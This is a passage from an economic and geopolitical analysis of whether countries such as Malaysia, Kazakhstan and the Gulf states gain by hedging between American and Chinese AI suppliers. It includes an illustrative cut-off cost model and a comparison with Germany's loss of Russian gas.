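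Kazakhstan's minerals may explain some of this patience. The country produces about two-fifths of the world's uranium and has reserves of other minerals that Pax Silica is meant to secure. Expelling it would push those supplies towards China.

But Washington also loses little by waiting. In November Kazakhstan signed preliminary agreements for another 480 megawatts of data centres, according to Telecompaper's *Kazakhstan signs data centre deals with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid, Firebird*. At the Batam campus's ratio of 2.1 kilowatts per accelerator, that would power about 230,000 chips, five times as many as the reported licence covers. Each new batch will need American approval, and each application gives Washington another chance to bring up WAICO. One of the three partners, Gaw Capital, is based in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China, so chips for a data centre it owned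 would be especially hard to license.

Masalimova says her country is in a "very precarious spot", and that seems right. Kazakhstan has gained from both sides, but it has not hedged its computing power. If the United States stopped supplying Firebird, Kazakhstan would still have a vote in WAICO and a lot of Chinese investment, but neither would give it the computing power to run AI models.

### Malaysia

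Malaysia has come closer than Kazakhstan to hedging on hardware, because it has considered buying Huawei chips for government use. It also has far more American technology to lose. The Russian state agency Sputnik describes Malaysia as one of the world's fastest-growing AI data centre markets, partly because of American companies' projects, and as an important market for Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

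The Malaysian government's first attempt to use Huawei's chips lasted about a day. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, a week after Washington had warned the world about using Ascend chips. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips, something Washington had wanted.

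Malaysia considered Huawei chips again this year. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit project to give it more control over national data. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* adds that state-linked Telekom Malaysia is managing the project, which is supposed to keep sensitive government information inside the country.

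Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that Washington had named this chip in its 2025 warning and that no foreign government had yet openly defied the warning. Huawei's newer 950 line was still in limited production. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the government considered the choice purely commercial. A government may say this to avoid a quarrel, but it may also be true, which would mean Malaysia was hedging largely without intending to.

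The project would be small compared with Malaysia's private data centres. Epoch AI assumes that a newer Ascend chip costs $20,000. At that price, the project's entire budget of about $480 million would buy 24,000 chips and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. The Batam campus in Indonesia will have seven times as many chips, and better ones. Malaysia might also struggle to buy more 910Cs later, because Epoch AI expects that Huawei will this year run out of the foreign memory those chips need.

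Washington nevertheless took the project seriously. In late October the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, phoned Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask that American companies be included, according to *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), another Bloomberg story, published by Free Malaysia Today. Rubio argued, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, that Malaysia had made room for Huawei in its 5G network after first giving a contract to Ericsson of Sweden, so it could make room for Americans in AI. He proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division, and the United States offered $50 million towards the cost.

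Then the November licence rule made American chips harder for Malaysian companies to get. A week after it took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The partners included Dell and Supermicro, according to Tanner's *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*. The halt may last only until Nvidia works out how to comply with the rule, but buyers could not know that when they heard their orders would not arrive.

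Malaysian companies also came under suspicion. The utility company YTL Power had to deny a report that its data centres had helped Chinese customers access Nvidia chips (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*). The rule is meant to stop this kind of alleged activity, which is unrelated to the government's interest in Huawei.

Anwar sounded undeterred in an interview reported on 24 November by The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). He said that Malaysia leaned towards neither power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He also wanted foreign investors to pay for any help in protecting their supply chains, saying, "We are getting smart as a business."

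By 9 December, Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with Chinese technology and one with American, according to Bloomberg's sources. The government was unhappy about the request but willing to accommodate it. American limits on chip exports will not apply to the system that Washington backs. The $50 million is only about a tenth of the original budget, and the exemption could be worth more than that while other Malaysian buyers are waiting for servers. Neither government has announced a contract for either system, so Huawei's part in the project is still a plan.

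Malaysia has so far done much better than the exclusivity argument would predict. According to these accounts, Washington asked for a share of the project and did not insist on Huawei's removal. The Chinese bid seems to have brought Malaysia an American subsidy and a promise of chips, much as the auction theory of hedging predicts.

The two systems may still make a poor hedge. Malaysia had designed a single platform for all government data, some of it secret, and officials now have to decide which system will hold what. If they put tax records on the American system and health records on the Chinese one, losing either supplier would stop an essential service, and Malaysia would be exposed to two foreign governments instead of the one it had expected. Each system can back up the other only if it can take over the other's most important work, which requires copying the data, keeping spare capacity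 and making every application run on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. This would cost more than the single platform.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states faced this question earlier, when the Biden administration was less willing to let American companies sell to Huawei's customers. The main Emirati AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Officials in Washington worried that American chips and research might reach China through G42.

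In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In early 2024, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. This is the clearest known case of a buyer giving up Chinese hardware to get American technology.

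G42 gained a lot in return, and the Emirates became the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data centre programme. Chatham House argues that the Emirates bargained from strength, using their capital, energy and location to win major concessions, and describes them as a valued partner and "not a vassal state".

Two years after promising to remove Chinese hardware, G42 was still getting its chips a batch at a time. President Trump and the Emirati leadership announced a huge campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not let G42 buy chips on its own account until November. It capped the purchase at the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s and attached security and reporting requirements.

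G42's Chinese ties also gave it leverage with the United States, because it could offer to stop buying from Huawei. But the same ties led a US congressional committee to call for an investigation of G42 in January 2024, and they made every later chip sale harder to approve. Other governments might try to gain similar leverage by starting a relationship with Huawei that they could later offer to end, but few countries have enough money to make Washington overlook that kind of history.

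Saudi Arabia gave up less because it had less Chinese AI hardware to remove. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned company set up to make chips and electronics, said the company would pull out of China if the United States asked. Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, received permission for up to 35,000 GB300s at the same time as G42 and on similar terms. The conditions for both countries concerned the security of American chips and did not require either to cut all commercial ties with China.

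Many of those ties remain. Huawei equipment is still in the Gulf's mobile networks, and Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023. The venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 two months later, so building on a Chinese model evidently did not disqualify the company. Humain's use of a Chinese open model this year has not caused any visible trouble either.

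The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have sided with Washington on chips while using Chinese models and telecoms equipment. This has worked well for them so far, but it depends on continued American supply. If that supply stopped, the Chinese models would keep running on whatever chips the two countries still had, but neither has a large stock of Huawei's Ascend chips to add to them.

### Singapore

Singapore has tried hedging only with models. Its SEA-LION project built some earlier versions of its regional language model on Meta's Llama, then released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in late 2025. *The Real Export in China's AI Boom Is the Foundation* (2026), a column by Hasan Muhammad for the state-run China Economic Net, says the new version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is plausible for a compressed copy.

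Muhammad calls the switch to Qwen an easy engineering decision that nobody in Singapore presented as a geopolitical statement. He argues that Singapore can leave Qwen just as easily if something better appears, and that open models have therefore shifted power to those who build on them. SEA-LION is better evidence for this than most projects would be, because its engineers have already repeated their language training on American, Chinese and Swiss models.

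He also reports that Chinese cloud companies have 37 availability zones, or separate data centre sites, in Southeast Asia, compared with 30 for American companies. Chinese companies don't necessarily have more AI computing power there, because zones vary in size and many have no AI chips.

Singapore does not seem to have suffered for using Qwen. The United States accepted the country into Pax Silica soon afterwards, although the November licence rule and Nvidia's halt both apply to Singapore.

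Smuggling is a better explanation for the licences than the use of Qwen. Many Nvidia servers pass through Singapore, a trading hub, and in early 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. A country with the same ports but no Chinese models would probably have ended up on the list too. Singapore's experience suggests that aligning with Washington protects countries less than they might hope.

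### Egypt and Brazil

The Egyptian government has not yet chosen who will build its AI data centre. Сизов reports that Huawei is competing for the project and that this prompted the Trump administration to work on a rival bid. Chinese companies have already been courting Egyptian customers. Muhammad says that they have paid computing and training costs for some start-ups and helped develop Arabic-language models, and that a start-up can apply for up to $150,000 in Huawei cloud credits.

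Egypt can gain from the contest even if it eventually picks one supplier, provided the United States makes a real offer before the Chinese offers have made switching expensive. Muhammad cites the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which warns that dependence builds up when one Chinese supplier provides the network, the cloud and the applications together. Dependence also builds up with the complete packages in Washington's AI exports programme.

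Brazil has joined WAICO, and Huawei plans data centres there, but there is less evidence that the United States has tried to stop it. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) lists Brazil among the countries covered by the November rule, but not among those where Nvidia reportedly halted shipments. Nvidia may have treated Brazil differently because of the routes it thinks smugglers use, or because of the size of the market. The difference should not be read as a reward for Brazilian diplomacy.

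### Chinese models, memberships and chips

In these cases, Washington has tolerated the use of Chinese models, complained about membership of a Chinese-led organisation, and stepped in when a foreign government or its leading AI company wanted Chinese AI hardware. Singapore, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia all use Chinese models without any known penalty. Kazakhstan has received warnings about membership. Chinese hardware led to American pressure on G42, a telephone call to Anwar and a rival bid for Egypt.

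Malaysia is a partial exception, since it may end up with both Huawei's chips and American ones. One possible reason is that Biden's officials wanted Chinese hardware out of G42, while Trump's have put more effort into selling American technology. Another is that the Malaysian project is small and American companies have much larger investments in the country to protect. Washington may also see the two systems as a first step and press for Huawei's exclusion later, which Bloomberg's account doesn't rule out.

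The pattern has a commercial explanation as well as a strategic one. When Singapore moved from Llama to Qwen, it could keep using Nvidia's chips, so no American hardware company lost a sale. A Huawei data centre takes business from Nvidia, and probably from Amazon or Microsoft. If this is the main reason Washington tolerates the use of Chinese models, that tolerance could end once American developers began to lose a lot of money to them abroad. Security worries could also end it, particularly if a government used a Chinese model for military purposes.

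Beijing has been more tolerant of hedging than Washington. None of these countries is known to have lost access to Chinese technology for buying from Nvidia, and China kept investing in Kazakhstan after it joined Pax Silica. But Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Such limits would most affect countries whose only hedge is using Chinese models.

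In these few cases, dealing with China does not predict who gets American chips. In November, Kazakhstan belonged to both blocs and reportedly had a licence for 45,000 American chips, while buyers in Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, learned that their servers would not be coming. Either situation could soon change, but these cases give governments little reason to expect that giving up Chinese models would get them Nvidia chips faster.

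Five countries are too few to establish how risky hedging is. Even if each had faced a 45 percent chance of a lasting cut-off by now, there would be a 5 percent chance that all five escaped. The five countries are also not a random sample. Reporters write about Malaysia because it considered defying Washington, but not about a government that quietly dropped Huawei after a call from an American ambassador, or one that installed a few Huawei Ascend chips without anyone objecting.

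No lasting cut-off has yet tested any of these arrangements. The closest case was the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which was short and applied to foreigners everywhere. It worried foreign customers enough that Rubio cabled diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to the Reuters story *Exclusive-Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026), published in The Star. The cable suggests that Washington knows it would lose business after a cut-off, but customers can't rely on that to prevent one when American officials see a security emergency.

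If American supplies stopped tomorrow, Singapore and the Gulf states could keep running Qwen on the chips they own. Kazakhstan would have to ask Beijing for hardware that Chinese companies already want. Malaysia is the only one of the five countries known to be planning a national system on Chinese technology, and it has not yet announced a contract to build the system.

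## How the answer changes as AI becomes a larger part of an economy

A country that lost its American chips and models today would still have a working economy, because people do most of the work without AI. As AI takes on more of that work, a cut-off will do more damage. But Washington's threats will also be harder to resist, and a second supplier will cost more because the country will be buying more AI. Whether hedging becomes more attractive depends on which of these effects grows fastest.

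### AI's share of the economy now

The best figures are for the United States, which probably uses AI more than most of the countries that might hedge. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He estimates that the build-out has raised GDP by only 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom, mainly because the country imports most of the equipment. A country that makes no AI chips has to import nearly all of this equipment.

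Investment is a poor guide to dependence, because a data centre in Malaysia may mostly serve foreigners. A better measure is the AI cost share, α, the fraction of an economy's total costs spent on AI services. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American AI services brought in $164 billion in 2025, about 0.5 percent of GDP. The figure is rough because they had to assume that AI companies use half their computing power for inference and half for training and research.

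Spending has risen quickly since then. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). By the end of October, Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion, according to a securities filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These companies have customers worldwide, so α is probably still around 1 percent or less in the United States and lower in most other countries.

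Productivity statistics show little sign of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity appears small. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the paper suggests that the causes mostly predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment.

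Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) reports that Furman expects American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, and rejects Silicon Valley's hopes of 10 percent. After ten years, Furman's forecast would make output per hour about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise be, while growth of 10 percent a year would make it more than twice as high. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, so the rest have plenty of room to catch up even if the models stop improving.

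AI could also become important without taking a large share of spending. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94 percent a year. American spending on AI computing grew by a little over 140 percent in 2025, but the quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000 percent. Computer chips followed a similar pattern for decades, becoming essential while their share of GDP stayed modest. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may break this pattern once it can replace workers, because buyers will then compare its price with wages rather than with the price of last year's models. An economy with an AI cost share of 30 percent would probably be paying AI suppliers for a lot of work that people do now.

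### An illustrative model of a cut-off

A simple model can show how the cost of a cut-off grows with α. Its numbers are illustrative, and they also depend on ω, the share of AI spending that goes to the supplier the country might lose, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. If σ is 3 and one supplier raises its price by 1 percent, its sales fall by about 3 percent relative to its rivals'. A high σ means the suppliers' products are nearly interchangeable.

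When the main supplier leaves, buyers turn to the others, whose products suit them less well. In the standard version of this model, the cost of a given amount of useful AI work rises by a factor of (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1)). If ω is 0.9 and σ is 3, AI work becomes about 3.2 times as expensive.

AI is only part of the economy's costs, however. If the country keeps spending the same share of its money on AI, its overall costs rise by 3.2 to the power of α. With α at 0.05, they rise by 5.9 percent, so the country's income buys 5.6 percent less. In general, the loss of real income is:

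1 − (1 − ω)^(α/(σ − 1))

This adapts a result from trade theory. *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, by Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, showed that many trade models give the same answer to how a foreign shock changes a country's real income. The change depends only on the share of spending that goes to domestic goods, before and after the shock, and on the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly imports respond to trade costs. For example, a country that spends 80 percent of its money on domestic goods and has a trade elasticity of 5 would lose 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or 4.4 percent, of its real income if all imports stopped. In the AI version, the remaining suppliers take the place of domestic producers, σ − 1 takes the place of the trade elasticity, and α scales the loss down because only one input is affected.

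Suppose an aligned country buys 90 percent of its AI from American suppliers, and a hedging country only 50 percent. Each faces a 10 percent chance a year of a cut-off that lasts a year. The hedging country also pays 0.1 percent of its income for engineers, testing and a second set of software. Malaysia's 2 billion ringgit project would take about the same share of the country's income if the money were all spent in one year. The hedging country pays another 5 percent of its AI spending because the second supplier is more expensive or less convenient.

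The table shows the results with σ at 3, as percentages of national income.

| AI cost share (α) | Loss in a cut-off, aligned | Loss in a cut-off, hedging | Expected yearly cost of alignment | Expected yearly cost of hedging, 10 percent risk | Expected yearly cost of hedging, 20 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
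| 0.30 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.92 | 2.59 | 3.57 |

If hedging doesn't change the risk of a cut-off, it wastes money when AI makes up 1 percent of costs, barely pays at 5 percent, and clearly pays at 30 percent. If hedging doubles the risk, it costs more than alignment at all three percentages.

In the middle row, an economy of $1 trillion, somewhat smaller than Indonesia's, would have an expected loss of $5.6 billion a year from alignment. Hedging at the same risk would cost $5.2 billion a year on average, including a certain $3.5 billion to keep the second supplier. The average saving of $0.4 billion a year is small for a country that must spend $3.5 billion every year to get it.

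### Why a larger share does not settle the question

As AI's share of the economy (α) grows, hedging avoids larger expected losses but also costs more. While α is small, each extra percentage point raises the expected loss avoided by about 0.08 percent of income and the cost of the second supplier by 0.05 percent of income. The difference, 0.03 percent per point, covers the fixed cost of 0.1 percent once α reaches about 3.5 percent.

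If hedging doubles the risk, each extra percentage point of α saves only 0.046 percent of income and still costs 0.05 percent. The country then loses money on the second supplier even before the fixed cost, and the loss grows as it uses more AI. The answer therefore depends much more on how Washington reacts than on how much AI the country uses. Hedging stops paying if it raises the yearly risk from 10 percent to more than 12.2 percent when α is 5 percent, or to more than 13.4 percent when α is 30 percent.

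These margins are narrow, and nobody can estimate the risk of a cut-off that precisely. The evidence on exclusivity suggests that the extra risk is small for a country that downloads Chinese models and larger for one that installs Chinese chips. Open models are also cheap, and their low cost matters as much as the risk. If the second supplier cost nothing extra, hedging would be worthwhile at 5 and 30 percent even with double the risk. But models alone can't bring ω down to 0.5 while most of the chips they run on are American.

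The fixed cost is a bigger obstacle for small countries. If a second system costs $500 million a year to maintain, that is 0.05 percent of a $1 trillion economy but 2.5 percent of a $20 billion one. To justify that expense, Laos would need either a far larger AI cost share than Indonesia or neighbours willing to share the system.

Expected costs also understate how bad a disaster would be. A 10 percent chance of losing 29 percent of national income is an expected loss of 2.9 percent a year, but most governments would pay more than that to avoid a depression. Economists allow for this by giving extra weight to losses that would leave people much poorer. With a common choice of weights (a relative risk aversion of 3), alignment at the 30 percent share is as bad as a certain loss of 4.6 percent. Hedging with double the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 3.8 percent, so it becomes the better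 choice. At a 5 percent share, the same adjustment isn't enough to favor hedging. This is the best reason to think that hedging becomes more attractive as AI grows, even if Washington punishes it.

### When AI is hard to replace

The model's predictions depend heavily on σ, and the value of 3 is only a guess. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses 6 for substitution between different countries' versions of most goods and services, and 1.78 for financial services, where good substitutes are hard to find. With α at 5 percent, the aligned country's loss would be 2.3 percent if σ is 6 and 13.7 percent if it is 1.78. AI models for translation may be closer to ordinary goods in how easily they can be replaced, and systems for scientific research may be closer to financial services.

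The model also assumes that a country can make do with less AI by using more workers and other inputs. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi have studied inputs that are hard to replace. When such an input becomes scarce, its price rises so much that buyers spend a larger share of their money on it, even though they get less. The share they spent before the crisis therefore understates the damage. Electricity, for example, is a small part of most firms' costs, but few could operate without it.

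The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else is 1. If it is 0.5 instead and α is 30 percent, the aligned country's loss rises from 29 to 34 percent, and AI's share of spending rises from 30 to 43 percent. If α is 5 percent, the loss rises from 5.6 to 7.4 percent. These increases are fairly modest because the country can still buy as much AI as it wants at 3.2 times the old price.

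That may be the model's least realistic assumption. After a cut-off, the aligned country's remaining suppliers would have to increase their sales to it tenfold, from 10 percent of its AI spending to all of it, while the hedging country's would only have to double theirs. Huawei has few chips to spare, and switching to them takes time.

The next table shows how much income the country loses if, for a year, its remaining suppliers can't deliver more than they did before. The country uses the money it saves to buy other things.

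| AI cost share (α) | Aligned, suppliers can expand | Aligned, suppliers can't expand | Hedging, suppliers can expand | Hedging, suppliers can't expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | 29.2 | 55.4 | 9.9 | 16.1 |

Slow switching strengthens the case for hedging because it hurts an aligned country much more than a hedged one. Hedging is now the better choice in both rows, even if it doubles the risk. With α at 5 percent, for example, hedging would cost 0.89 percent of income a year, and alignment would cost 1.21 percent.

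If AI is also hard to replace with other inputs, the estimated losses can become extreme. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and an AI cost share of only 5 percent, the aligned country would lose about 60 percent of its income and the hedging country 6 percent. A 60 percent loss is hard to believe, since people would go back to doing some of the work themselves within the year. But reasonable-looking assumptions can change the estimate tenfold, so a government should find out which of its services could run without AI before relying on any single figure.

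In these results, hedging helps a country only if its second supplier is already running when the cut-off comes. If a contract with Huawei begins after that, the country would fare like an aligned one for months. Few Chinese chips are available, so the arrangement in the hedging columns is mostly unavailable for now.

### How dependence invites coercion

The calculations so far hold the risk of a cut-off fixed, but a supplier may be more tempted to use its power as the buyer's dependence grows. If that raised the risk from 10 to 20 percent for aligned and hedging countries alike, then in the original model, at the 30 percent share, alignment would cost 5.8 percent of income a year and hedging 3.6 percent. Hedging becomes more attractive when the risk rises for everyone, as it does with a blanket order like the one in June.

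A supplier can also gain from a threat without carrying it out. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis as a negotiation in which the buyer concedes half the difference between its own losses and the supplier's. Suppose the buyer would lose 5 from a cut-off and the supplier would lose 1. The buyer then concedes 2 to end the crisis. If growing dependence raises their losses to 29 and 3, the concession rises to 13. The losses are political as well as economic, so a public willing to put up with shortages weakens the threat.

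Clayton and colleagues give the more powerful country, which they call the hegemon, a stronger position. It makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand of a foreign firm and threatens to cut off the firm's supplies if it refuses. The firm accepts any demand that costs it less than losing those supplies would. In the illustrative model with α at 30 percent, an aligned country might therefore give up as much as 29 percent of its income to avoid a cut-off, and a hedging country at most 10 percent. A hedge would protect its owner from large demands even if no cut-off ever came, a benefit that the expected costs above leave out.

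The theory also explains why a hegemon would want exclusivity. Its power comes from the gap between what its customers have now and what they would have without it. It can widen the gap by making its own products cheap and attractive, or by getting customers to use less of the alternatives, which then stay small and poor. The State Department's draft letter and the American subsidy for Malaysia's second AI system both fit this description, although neither proves that Washington thinks in these terms. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) also concludes, from political science, that states controlling a hub resist their dependents' efforts to diversify.

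A hegemon that can pressure companies does not have to persuade governments. A second paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), points out that a company weighs only its own losses from complying. A Thai bank might drop a Chinese cloud provider to keep its American models and consider the loss small. If every large Thai company did the same, the provider might close its local data centre, and Thailand would lose its second supplier without any decision by its government.

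A small amount of diversification can remove much of the hegemon's power, which is the most encouraging finding for countries that want to hedge. By the first paper's formula, the cost of a country's foreign financial services would rise about nineteenfold if a supplier of 90 percent of them withdrew, but about eightfold if that supplier provided only 80 percent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that another provider with a 10 percent share could let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion without becoming dependent on the new provider.

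In the AI model, reducing ω from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss at the 30 percent share from 29 to 21 percent, while reducing it from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the loss only from 13 to 10 percent. The first Chinese supplies therefore help much more than later ones, so hedging can be useful even if Huawei has few chips to sell.

However, a small hedge is a poor choice if Washington punishes all dealings with China equally, whatever their size. Even with no running costs, a hedge that moved ω from 0.9 to 0.8 would no longer be worthwhile if it raised the yearly risk from 10 percent to about 14 percent. One that moved ω to 0.5 would remain worthwhile until the risk reached nearly 30 percent. A few thousand Ascend chips might provoke the same response as a large cluster while protecting the country much less.

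Diversification can also go too far. Clayton and colleagues find that when every country subsidises its own alternative, the world loses economies of scale. In their simplest model, every country ends up worse off than if nobody had used coercion. A hegemon can prevent some of this by binding itself not to exploit its customers, which gives them less reason to leave. By this reasoning, a credible American promise never to repeat the June suspension could do more to keep customers than a ban on Chinese technology.

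Their estimates use 2019 data on finance and on other goods and services, so they don't measure the effects of AI directly. They also look at the medium run, when firms have time to adjust, and leave the effects of competition between hegemons to later research. A country that deals with both Washington and Beijing could face demands from each, or get better offers because the two are competing.

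### Germany without Russian gas

Germany recently lost its main supplier of an important input, natural gas. In 2021 gas provided about 27 percent of the country's primary energy, and 55 percent of that gas came from Russia (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023, *The Power of Substitution*). On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine economists, including Baqaee and Moll, forecast that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022, *What if?*). GDP had fallen by 4.5 percent in 2020, the pandemic year.

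German industry and the government thought this far too optimistic. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) quotes the German chancellor as calling it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022, and the German economy did not collapse. Brookings' *The Power of Substitution* (2023) reports that gas consumption fell by 20 percent while GDP grew by 2 percent in 2022. GDP then shrank by 0.5 percent in the last quarter of the year and by 0.1 percent in the next. The cut-off may still have slowed growth in 2022, since the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Real wages fell more that year than in any other since 1950. But Moll and colleagues judged the direct costs "moderate and manageable",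 and the forecast was much closer to the outcome than the warnings were.

The AI model gives a similar result for German gas. At €50 per megawatt-hour, roughly the European wholesale price in 2021, the 905 terawatt-hours that Germany used would have cost €45 billion, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. With ω at 0.55 and σ at 3, losing Russian gas would lower income by about 0.5 percent, which is the bottom of the forecast range. The higher forecasts account for the difficulty of replacing gas quickly.

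The economist Tarek Hassan argues in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution by Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann* (2023) that the forecast held because policy let high gas prices push households and factories to use less. He adds that the shock may have been major for BASF but not for the whole economy. A government that lost most of its AI supply could likewise let the price of the remaining computing power rise, while reserving enough for hospitals and other essential services. It should also be careful about relying on forecasts from the companies with the most to lose.

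Germany's experience is still a weak guide to an AI cut-off. Norwegian gas heats a house as well as Russian gas, so σ was much higher than it would be between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. Germany could also buy gas from many countries, including by ship, whereas a country without AI chips has few suppliers to choose from. Russian gas stopped in stages over several months, and Germany used the time to fill its storage tanks. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such warning in June, and cloud computing can't be stored in advance the way gas can.

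Above all, gas was a small part of the German economy's costs, and the country could keep importing products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia. If AI had taken over a large part of a country's office work, replacements would be much harder to import. Germany could also recover once it found other gas, but a country that stayed without frontier AI might fall further behind its competitors every year.

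## How the speed of AI progress changes the choice

If AI improves slowly, a country that loses access to frontier AI will fall behind slowly. If cheap models soon catch up with the best ones, it may hardly fall behind at all. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil base their advice to middle powers on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", their name for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

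### Carnegie's four scenarios

Fast progress and a large gap between American and Chinese models produce what the Carnegie researchers call Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, developers learn to prevent distillation, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The gap grows rapidly, and the US government can keep the best American models at home and has reason to do so. Allied governments may lobby for access for their own agencies, but the public gets little access.

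Some middle powers may do best in that world by holding a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. A country without such a position would be in serious trouble whether or not it had hedged.

The names of the other three scenarios suggest which combinations they describe. The last column of the table covers what each scenario would mean for hedging, a narrower question than the one Carnegie asks.

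| Progress | Gap | Carnegie's name | What it would mean for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | A second supplier can't replace the first, so bargaining power matters most |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Open models cover routine work, and a few uses need guaranteed American access |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Models are easy to replace, but a country needs chips and must adopt AI quickly |
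| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Hedging is easy, and money is better spent on adoption |

If AI progress depends on ever more computing power, it will be faster and will also favour whoever has the most chips. The world could move from one scenario to another, so a government can't plan for only one.

Winter-Levy and colleagues think leverage over the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in the dangerous ones. When the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to gather information, keep their options open and insure against the worst outcomes.

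### What a lag costs

A simple formula shows how the two variables work together. Suppose AI adds g to income each year at the frontier, and a country uses models that are L years behind. If its users lose the whole difference between old and new models, the country's income is lower than it would be at the frontier by:

1 − e^(−gL)

The table gives the loss as a percentage of income. The eight-month lag is the US government's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The longer lags would apply to a country that received no new models for two or five years.

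| Growth that AI adds each year | 8 months behind | 2 years behind | 5 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 percent (Furman's forecast) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 percent | 3.3 | 9.5 | 22.1 |
| 20 percent | 12.5 | 33.0 | 63.2 |

A country that stays eight months behind the leader still grows as fast, but reaches each level of income eight months later. At Furman's rate of growth, the loss is small. At 20 percent a year, the delay costs the country an eighth of its income. By this formula, the loss is also the most a country should give up each year to use frontier models instead of open ones, for instance by accepting an exclusivity condition.

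The assumption that users lose the whole difference is pessimistic. Many offices take longer than eight months to start using a new model, and a hospital's appointment system may work as well with last year's. If only a quarter of the difference matters, an eight-month lag at 20 percent growth reduces income by 3.3 percent instead of 12.5. CFR also argues that building frontier models is only one path to faster growth and that the United States and China won't necessarily gain the most from AI. On the other hand, the formula leaves out military threats and markets where the second-best firm earns nothing.

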